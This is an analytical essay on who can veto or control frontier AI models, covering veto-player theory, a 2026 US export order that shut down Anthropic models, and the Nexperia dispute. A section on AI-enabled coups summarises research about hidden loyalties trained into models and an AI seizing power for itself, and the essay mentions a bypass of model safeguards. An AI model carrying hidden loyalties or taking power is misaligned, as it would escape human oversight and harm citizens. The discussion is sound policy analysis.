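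Suppose a developer offers a new model to 50 organisations and needs the agreement of three parties to change the number. A regulator prefers 20, the developer's board prefers 40, and the cloud host prefers 70 because it earns money from every customer. Each party accepts any new number closer to its preferred number than 50 is. The regulator accepts anything below 50, the board accepts numbers between 30 and 50, and the host accepts numbers between 50 and 90. No new number suits all three, so the number stays at 50. If the host had no say, the other two could agree on any number between 30 and 50.

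Adding a veto player can never widen the range, because a veto player can only reject options. Wider disagreement between veto players can also narrow it. If the board's ideal were 45, further from the regulator's, the board would reject anything below 40, and the range would shrink to 40 to 50. Tsebelis also found that a group deciding by majority vote is more open to change when its members disagree, because different majorities can form behind different proposals. A divided board may therefore accept a change that a united one would refuse.

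Adding a veto player doesn't always make change harder. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) calls a player "absorbed" if its position lies between those of the other veto players. If the regulator at 20 and the host at 70 both have vetoes, giving the board at 40 a veto adds nothing, because one of them would already block any change the board would block.

One of his examples is France in the 1980s, when President Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances proposed by a right-wing government. The government had to put the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. A president from the government's own side would not have counted as a separate veto player. Similarly, counting the parties who can block an AI model may overstate how hard it is to change anything, because several of them may want much the same thing.

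The outcome also depends on who makes the offer. In *Veto Players* (2002), Tsebelis describes an "agenda setter", who can make the others a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. If only the regulator and the board were involved, the regulator would propose a number just above 30, and the board would propose 40. Tsebelis does not treat a policy's resistance to change as good or bad in itself. People will want many veto players if they like the status quo and few if they dislike it.

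### Empty shops in Moscow

In the early 1990s many shops in Moscow stood empty while street kiosks in front of them were full of goods. Michael Heller's *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998) offers an explanation. In a commons, such as an open pasture, everyone may use a resource and nobody can keep others out, so people tend to overuse it. Heller called the opposite case an anticommons, where many people have a right to exclude others and the resource goes unused because a would-be user needs all of them to agree. In Moscow, thirteen official or semi-official bodies had a role in deciding how a shop could be used.

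An anticommons can reduce use even if everyone is willing to sell permission. Suppose 120 companies would use a model if it were free, and each £1 added to the monthly price drives one of them away. A single owner earns most by charging £60, which leaves 60 customers. If the developer and the host set separate fees, each does best by charging £40, so customers pay £80 and only 40 remain. With five parties, each charges £20, the total is £100 and 20 customers remain. The five together earn £2,000 a month, against £3,600 for the single owner, because each sets its fee without counting the revenue the other four lose when customers leave.

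In *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia* (2010), Brian Sawers doubts that divided rights explain the kiosks. Informal traders dominate retail in most poor countries, including those that never privatised as Russia did. A kiosk costs less than a shop, which matters to traders who can't borrow, and small mobile businesses find it easier to avoid taxes, corrupt officials and gangsters. Sawers also points out that calling a resource underused is a value judgement.

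Both objections apply to AI. A developer that shelves a model may lack chips or money rather than permission. A regulator that keeps a dangerous model off the market would not consider it underused. The concept of an anticommons is therefore more useful for describing the obstacles a developer faces than for judging whether they should exist.

### Who can block a model

In the table, the "exporting state" is the home country of the company that makes the model or the chips, and the "host state" is the country where the data centre is.

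| Party | Means | Before release | Once the model is running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's board | Authority over the managers | Can refuse to release it | Can end the developer's own service, but not copies that others hold |
| Cloud host | Custody of the servers, terms of service | Can decline to host it | Can shut it down on its own machines |
| Chip maker | Sales, repairs, certificates for protected chips | Can refuse to supply chips | Can usually only withhold replacements and support |
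| Exporting state | Export controls, sanctions | Can forbid supply to foreigners | Can order a company under its law to cut users off |
| Host state | Police and power over its territory | Can refuse permits or electricity | Can seize the machines or cut their power |
| Regulator | Approvals, bans, fines | Can refuse approval, if the law requires it | Can order a withdrawal that others must carry out |
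| Court | Injunctions, damages | Can forbid release if somebody sues | Can order the service to stop, often after months |
| Large customer | Contracts | Can decline to buy | Can stop only its own use |

Holders of golden shares and trustees of purpose trusts mostly act through the board. Anyone who holds a required part of a decryption key can also prevent the model from starting by withholding it.

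A large customer has much less power to block a model than its budget suggests. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the next day Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. Harris and Cho (2026), in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, think the government's action contributed to that. To keep a model from everyone else, a large customer needs another power, such as the power to make law.

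Actors that can block a model can also resist each other. Microsoft has promised Europeans that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European cloud services, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI. As the host, Microsoft might therefore obstruct the exporting state, but the service might be suspended while the court considered the case.

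### Consent to begin and power to stop

Tsebelis noted that "default solution" would be more exact than "status quo", because what matters is the result if the parties reach no agreement. For a model awaiting release, the default is no public release. Any party whose consent the developer needs can therefore block the release by doing nothing.

A model that people already use keeps running by default. If the regulator, the board and the host all had to agree to withdraw it, any one of them could keep it in service by refusing. The model loses this protection if one party has the power to halt it alone.

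Suppose five independent parties can each block a frontier model alone, and each has a 10% chance of using that power in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so the chance that at least one does is 41%. If blocking the model required any two of the five to act, the chance would fall to about 8%, and if it required all five, the chance would be one in 100,000.

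Suppose five parties can each stop a model, and each has a 10% chance of doing so in a given year. Their decisions are unlikely to be independent in practice. If all five reacted identically to the same alarms, the chance that the model stops that year would be only 10%. If their concerns differed so much that no two ever acted in the same year, it would be 50%. Estimating the chance therefore requires knowing what would alarm each party as well as how many parties there are.

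The power to stop can also end a deadlock. In the example with 50 organisations, the regulator wanted 20 but could not change the number. If it could close the service alone, and nobody could reopen the service without its consent, it would have a reason to close it, because no users is closer to its ideal (20 away) than 50 users (30 away).

Once the service is closed, the status quo is zero. The board and the host now prefer any of the numbers they were arguing about to zero, and the regulator accepts anything up to 40. If the regulator makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can get 20. If the board makes the offer, the board can get 40. Either way, the regulator does better than it could have by negotiating while the service was running.

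### The export controls of June 2026

Something similar happened with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for the government to evaluate frontier models. A week later Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, and Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was built on Mythos, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from using Mythos's hacking abilities.

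Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that officials had told the company they knew of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That act lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may help develop weapons of mass destruction. The department regularly sends such "is-informed" letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. RUSI quotes a different justification, the protection of "emerging and foundational technologies", which comes from another part of the act, so it is unclear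 which power the department used.

This letter covered all foreign nationals, whereas such letters usually concern particular buyers. Just Security calls its breadth unprecedented. In practice it also shut out Americans, because Anthropic could not tell them apart from its other users.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A developer with such checks could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. The government would then probably face fewer complaints at home, which might make it more willing to issue one.

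No other party had to agree to the shutdown. European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in Evian but did not discuss the order, according to RUSI. After the summit, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a threat to national security, and the White House and the company began working on a way to judge how serious a model's flaws are. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic made security commitments.

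The government had closed the service first and negotiated afterwards, like the regulator in the example. It is hard to tell how much the government gained by this, because outsiders don't know what terms it would have accepted on 11 June. Anthropic might also have made some of the same commitments without the shutdown.

Going to court would probably not have helped the company much in time. Anthropic got a first ruling in its dispute with the Pentagon 17 days after it sued, and the export controls lasted 18 days. The 2018 act also exempts decisions made under it from the statute that companies normally use to challenge government agencies, though a company could still argue that an order was unconstitutional.

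### Was one party right to act alone?

Anthropic had itself called the technology dangerous. It had given an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to only about 50 partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

In an emergency, the power to stop a model is most useful if one party can exercise it alone. Hackers could use an unprotected model within hours, while a government that needed the agreement of the developer, the host and a few allies could easily take weeks to act.

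Anthropic accepted part of this argument. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected that the order met none of these conditions and that the evidence was too weak. According to the company, the method unlocked Mythos's hacking abilities in only one specific instance, and also worked on other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic argued that if such a finding were enough to withdraw a model, no developer could release new models.

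Anthropic itself made the claim that the flaw was minor. But Harris and Cho cite a December 2025 report in which Britain's AI Security Institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. If any weakness justifies an order, officials could stop any model they chose. That makes their reasons for choosing this one more important, and the government has not explained why it singled out Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon led some observers to suspect that the order was a further punishment.

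Others thought the order made little sense as policy. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, called it "simply cartoonish" for a government to keep the British away from American models while it favoured selling advanced chips to China. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, expected the order to drive Chinese-born researchers in American laboratories back to China.

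The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the power itself more than to this use of it. The government does not have to publish its reasons, meet a set threshold or offer an appeal, so any president could use the same power against a company whose chatbot he considered biased. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, has said the administration would probably impose such controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". A company could still go to court, contrary to Cato's claim, since Anthropic had already won a constitutional case against a different government order. But the company would struggle to prove retaliation without seeing the government's reasons.

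Clearer rules would need an act of Congress. Just Security suggests that without wider safety rules the Commerce Department may have no option but to send private letters to individual companies. American legislation normally needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, and Tsebelis expects officials and judges to make more decisions themselves in countries where changing the law is difficult. The June order fits that prediction, but one case is weak support.

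### From stopping to approving

By July 2026 the government was also deciding who could start using a model. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of partners with early access to new models, under programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak respectively. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources, on whom the report relies, disagreed.

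Officials can withhold approval more easily than they can order a shutdown. The June order took a product away from people who were already using it, and it made headlines the same night. A company that never gets on a partner list loses no existing access, and its absence may not become public. Officials can also delay a decision without formally refusing.

RUSI contrasts the American executive order of 2 June with the EU's AI Act. The Act's published articles set out the AI Office's powers to demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. The order uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government should see first, so a developer cannot know in advance whether its next model will cross it, and cannot prepare as it could for a published test.

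### Going to another model

Moscow's shoppers could still buy from the kiosks, and while Fable 5 was unavailable, Anthropic's customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8 or competitors' models. If Fable 5 saved a bank's programmers ten hours a week each and the best alternative saved them nine, each programmer lost one hour a week because of the order, plus the trouble of switching. A veto over one model therefore matters only to the extent that the model is better than the next best one.

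How easily a user can get around a veto depends on who holds it. If a company's board withdraws a model, customers can go to a competitor. The US government can restrict every American developer at once, so foreign customers would need a Chinese or European model, or an open-weight one they had already downloaded. A chip maker is harder to avoid, because many foreign projects that train their own models still depend on Nvidia.

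RUSI expects the June order to push other governments towards open weights and models of their own. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Chile's president announced a model for Latin America, Latam-GPT, in February 2026. A British group that includes the arms maker BAE Systems has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Most of these efforts began before the order, so they are better evidence of a longer trend than of the order's effects.

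Substitution works least well for the abilities that worried the government. According to RUSI, open-weight models have nearly caught up on some tests of hacking skill, but closed models are still better at the hardest parts of exploiting software flaws. The June order could therefore have delayed a few skilled attackers while mostly inconveniencing people who wanted help with ordinary programming. If open models also catch up at exploiting software flaws, a similar order would do little to stop attackers.

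Girnus noted that American restrictions on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s mostly failed. But encryption programs could run on an ordinary home computer, whereas a model with a trillion weights needs a server with several AI chips. A government that controls the chip supply can still limit how widely people use a model after they have downloaded it.

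## Which form of control becomes political power, and for whom?

A party has political power if it can get other people to comply with its wishes or can act without their consent. The US government used the first kind of power when it got Anthropic to switch off two models in a day. Russian airlines used the second when they flew leased aircraft for years against the owners' wishes. A bank that uses Claude to sort its post benefits from the model, but that doesn't let it make anyone do anything. Theorists trace political power to different sources, and some of their explanations fit AI better than others.

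### Officials who don't own their tools

The German sociologist Max Weber thought that rulers became strong by taking over the means of governing, such as money, buildings and weapons. His lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) defines a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly of the legitimate use of force within a territory. Its rulers need these means and an obedient staff. A feudal vassal paid for the administration of his own district and brought his own equipment to war, so his lord had to share power with him. The modern state began when princes took the means of governing away from such private holders. Tax officials today don't own the money they collect, and soldiers don't own their tanks.

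By Weber's standard, the Pentagon's position in early 2026 was partly feudal, because Anthropic supplied its own equipment and expected some say over its use. Officials objected much as a prince might have. Weber added that the vassal's legitimate claim to his land came from the overlord. Similarly, a developer depends on the state's courts for whatever title it has.

The comparison with vassals is weaker when it comes to seizing equipment, because a model, unlike a vassal's horses, can be copied. A state can get a copy without expropriating anyone, as Los Alamos did with OpenAI's o3, but it may still need the developer for the next version.

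Weber also asked why staff obey. They may believe in the ruler's right to command, but they also want pay and honour, and he called the fear of losing these the "final and decisive basis" of their solidarity with the ruler. A model has no salary or reputation to lose, and how far it follows orders depends on its training. Whoever trains the model therefore has some of the influence that used to belong to the paymaster.

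### The ability to benefit

Weber was interested in who controls people, while Ribot and Peluso's *A Theory of Access* (2003) starts from who benefits from a resource. It defines property as the right to benefit from things and access as the ability to do so, and compares access to a "bundle of powers". For example, a woman may own a field and get nothing from it because she can't pay for labour or reach a market. According to *Access revisited*, which introduces a collection of later work on the theory, property is only one of many sets of factors that determine who benefits.

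Someone who steals a model and has the chips to run it may get more from it than a start-up with a licence but no chips.

Benefiting from a model is different from having power over other people. Ribot and Peluso distinguish those who control access from those who have to maintain their own. The agriculture ministry has to maintain its access, while the developer, host and regulator control it, because each can take it away. The thief is harder to classify because he can act without the owner's consent but has no hold over anyone else until he uses the model against them.

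Being able to control access doesn't settle who should control it. Fried quotes Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical on AI, which calls for "discrediting the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern".

### Hubs that a government can reach

Some governments control access to networks far beyond their borders. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain this by the shape of the networks that carry money and information. Newcomers prefer to connect where many others already are, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. A state with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

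A state with authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub to monitor others or cut them off. Farrell and Newman compared the internet with SWIFT, a Belgium-based service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. The United States and its European allies could both monitor SWIFT and exclude countries from it, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could collect information from American companies without its allies' help, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering those companies to cut a country off.

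The export controls of June 2026 showed that closed AI models are more like SWIFT, a chokepoint that governments can use, than like the internet. The Commerce Department could use an existing law against an American company without any ally's agreement. Days later, Fried reports, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and limit it at first to approved partners. OpenAI accepted, perhaps for its own reasons, but it had just seen the government impose controls on a competitor. Once a government has used a chokepoint, it can probably get companies to comply by asking.

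Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers from their theory, because a buyer who is cut off can go elsewhere. Open-weight models are becoming more like such commodities. Countries also build ways around hubs. Britain dominated the undersea telegraph cables before the First World War, so Germany tried to develop wireless. Governments that fine-tune open models today are doing something similar, but they still need chips, and the chip trade has its own hubs.

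### A coup with fewer people

In Weber's account, a ruler needs a staff. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if a ruler no longer needed one. Coups have always needed soldiers to seize buildings and officials to keep the ministries working, any of whom may refuse or warn somebody. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove that check.

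Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways control over AI could become political power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him. Engineers could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later buys. A few people at a developer or in a government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons.

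A plot is less likely to be reported when it needs fewer people. Suppose, for illustration, that a plot needs 500 officers and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is about 0.7%. If AI reduces the group to five people, that chance rises to about 95%.

Staff have blocked decisions by people with legal authority before. In 2023, OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated by threatening to leave. Their threat would have been much weaker if AI systems could have done their work.

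No known coup has used AI in this way, so the argument is a forecast. A plotter would still need physical force, and troops loyal to the government could switch off the data centres his AI systems depend on. A commenter on the article's LessWrong page argued that a plotter who relies on AI to seize power can't easily use people to keep it under control, so the AI could take power for itself. This risk makes a reckless plotter more dangerous, though it might deter a careful one.

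Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and auditors to check models for hidden loyalties. Trained refusals would protect citizens against a plotter with operational control. But the appeals court in Washington has accepted that the Pentagon may treat a supplier's ability to train restrictions into a model as a security risk. Protecting citizens in this way is compatible with the Pentagon's concern only if the government and the supplier agree in advance on what the model should refuse.

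### What each holder gains

The grid below concerns a closed frontier model that runs in a foreign data centre. Each cell gives what the holder gains, what the gain depends on and how long it lasts.

| Holder | Title | Physical custody | Operational control | Veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Licence fees and lawsuits. Needs willing courts. Weakens once the weights are public. | Private use and a base for the next model. Needs security and compute. Lasts until better models appear. | Sets limits and installs updates. Needs a login. Ends when it hands over a copy, though the training stays. | Can withhold new versions. Needs a lead over rivals. Lasts as long as the lead. |
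| Cloud host | Rent from its servers. Needs customers. Lasts until the machines age. | Can copy or delete readable files. Needs staff and power. Ends when the developer removes them, unless the host kept a copy. | Can run the model for itself. Needs engineers. Lasts until someone enforces the licence. | Can close an account in an afternoon. Needs customers with no ready alternative. Lasts until they move. |
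| Developer's home state | Can buy or nationalise the rights. Needs a law and usually compensation. Lasts as long as the law. | A copy on its own network. Needs the developer for updates. Lasts until the copy is outdated. | Directs its agencies' copies. Needs a model that won't refuse. Lasts as long as the copy is useful. | Can cut off foreigners in a day. Needs authority over the company. Lasts until users find a substitute. |
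| Foreign host state | Rights under its own law. Needs other states' recognition to sell abroad. Lasts indefinitely at home. | Seized servers and readable files. Needs to act before the developer deletes them. Lasts until chips fail or the model is outdated. | Can use the model for its own purposes. Needs engineers and electricity. Lasts as long as the chips. | Can close the site. Needs a developer that wants to stay. May work only once. |
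| Thief | Nothing, since no court would recognise a claim. | A copy to run or sell. Needs secrecy. Lasts until free models are as good. | Can remove refusals and set any task. Needs compute and skill. Lasts while the thief stays hidden. | Can threaten to publish the weights. Needs the owner to believe it. Ends on publication. |

Ownership mostly brings money. A developer can turn money into political power by lobbying or funding campaigns, but that takes time and may fail. A veto can make others comply the same day if they have no alternative.

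### Nexperia

From autumn 2025, different parties held ownership, custody, operational control and vetoes at the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia. Nexperia makes simple chips that car manufacturers use in large numbers. It was once part of Philips, and the Chinese company Wingtech bought it at the end of the 2010s. Its European factories made wafers, the silicon discs that contain the chips, and a plant in Dongguan, southern China, did much of the assembly and testing. About 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from that plant, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

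On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy ministry, citing national security, issued an order covering Nexperia under a 1952 law. The order gave the minister a veto, the power to block or reverse the company's decisions but not to run it. In October the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, suspended Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and the founder of its owner, Wingtech. The court also placed the votes on Wingtech's shares under independent administration, though Wingtech still owned the shares.

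China then blocked exports of Nexperia's chips from the Chinese plant, and Honda had to stop making some cars. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Beijing lifted its ban after President Trump met Xi Jinping in late October, and that the Dutch government gave up its powers in November as a "show of goodwill". Meanwhile, the Dutch head office had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and it complained that the Chinese unit was ignoring its instructions.

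Both governments withdrew their vetoes within weeks, but the company remained split. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management and kept its October measures in force, according to Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026). The Chinese unit looked for other wafers, and its top executive said it went from the cutoff to mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers in under 11 months, according to Zhang's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026) in the state-run China Daily. That is the unit's own account, but Yicai Global also reports that the Dongguan plant resumed work.

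Legal ownership did not secure control at two levels of the Nexperia group. Wingtech owned Nexperia but could not use most of its votes. Nexperia's Dutch company owned the Chinese subsidiaries, but Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026) reports that it could not get financial information about them. Nexperia booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses after losing control of five of these subsidiaries, although its 2025 revenue held steady at $2.04 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026).

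Courts on each side deepened the split. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of Dutch companies' assets, including Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). In November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

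| Party | What it started with | What it had by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wingtech | The shares and the votes | The shares, without most of the votes |
| Dutch minister | Power to block decisions | A suspended order, while the court's measures still limited Wingtech |
| Nexperia's Dutch managers | The head office and European factories | The business outside China, free of Wingtech's instructions |
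| Chinese unit's managers | The Dongguan plant | A largely separate business with its own wafers |
| Chinese government | Power to block exports | The suspension of the Dutch order, but not the return of Wingtech's votes |

Wingtech's shares lost more than 70% of their value between the start of 2026 and mid-November, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). The dispute may not explain the whole fall, since Wingtech had also been selling its business of assembling phones and other devices.

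Nexperia's court-appointed managers have proposed making the company's split official. ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia* (2026) describes a plan called "two circles", under which Wingtech would keep the Chinese business and outside investors would get a majority of the rest. Wingtech calls this expropriation. If Wingtech agreed, legal ownership would change to match the control each side already has.

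When Nexperia split, its Dutch side kept the wafers and its Chinese side kept the Dongguan plant, so both lost production. A frontier AI company could also split, but each side could keep the whole product. If a developer's foreign data centre broke away with readable weights, both sides could run the complete model the next day. They would fight over customers and chips, and neither could end the dispute by withholding the model from the other.

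### Does the state always win?

Owners depend on a state to enforce their title, and a state can override that title, but only where it can reach the people and things involved. The aircraft lessors, Russia's central bank and Wingtech all had good title and lost the use of their property when a government or court stepped in. But the Dutch court could not open the accounts of a factory in Dongguan, and Beijing could not give Wingtech its votes back. Courts can also limit their own state's power, as one did when it struck down a Pentagon designation of Anthropic.

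The argument is strongest for the United States, which has authority over the leading American developers, their staff and most of their machines. It is much weaker for a country that only hosts a data centre.

Others would expect whoever is running the system in a crisis to prevail. The Dongguan managers kept control of their plant despite orders from the Netherlands. With AI, the advantage could be larger, since an operator can do a lot in the hours before a court sits. But Anthropic was running Fable 5 itself in June 2026 and switched it off the day the order came. Its executives and most of its assets are in the United States. Operators prevail in a crisis if nobody can punish them afterwards, or if they expect to be the government by then. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about the second case.

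The case that political power lies with whoever makes the next model rests on existing copies becoming outdated. The Pentagon had its own copies of Claude Gov, yet its National Security Agency reportedly still turned to Anthropic for Mythos. But a supplier has this power only until its customers can replace it. Nexperia's head office had the wafers, and according to its Chinese unit, that advantage lasted less than a year.

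For AI, how long that hold lasts depends on how far the leading models stay ahead. A Stanford FSI memo describes two possible futures, one in which a few laboratories pull far ahead and another in which open models stay good enough for most purposes. In the second, a ministry that loses its supplier can download another model, so the developer has little power over it. In the first, the memo predicts that the United States would gain international leverage and an unusual view into other countries' affairs. The developer would then have a strong hold over foreign customers, but its home government could use that hold too.
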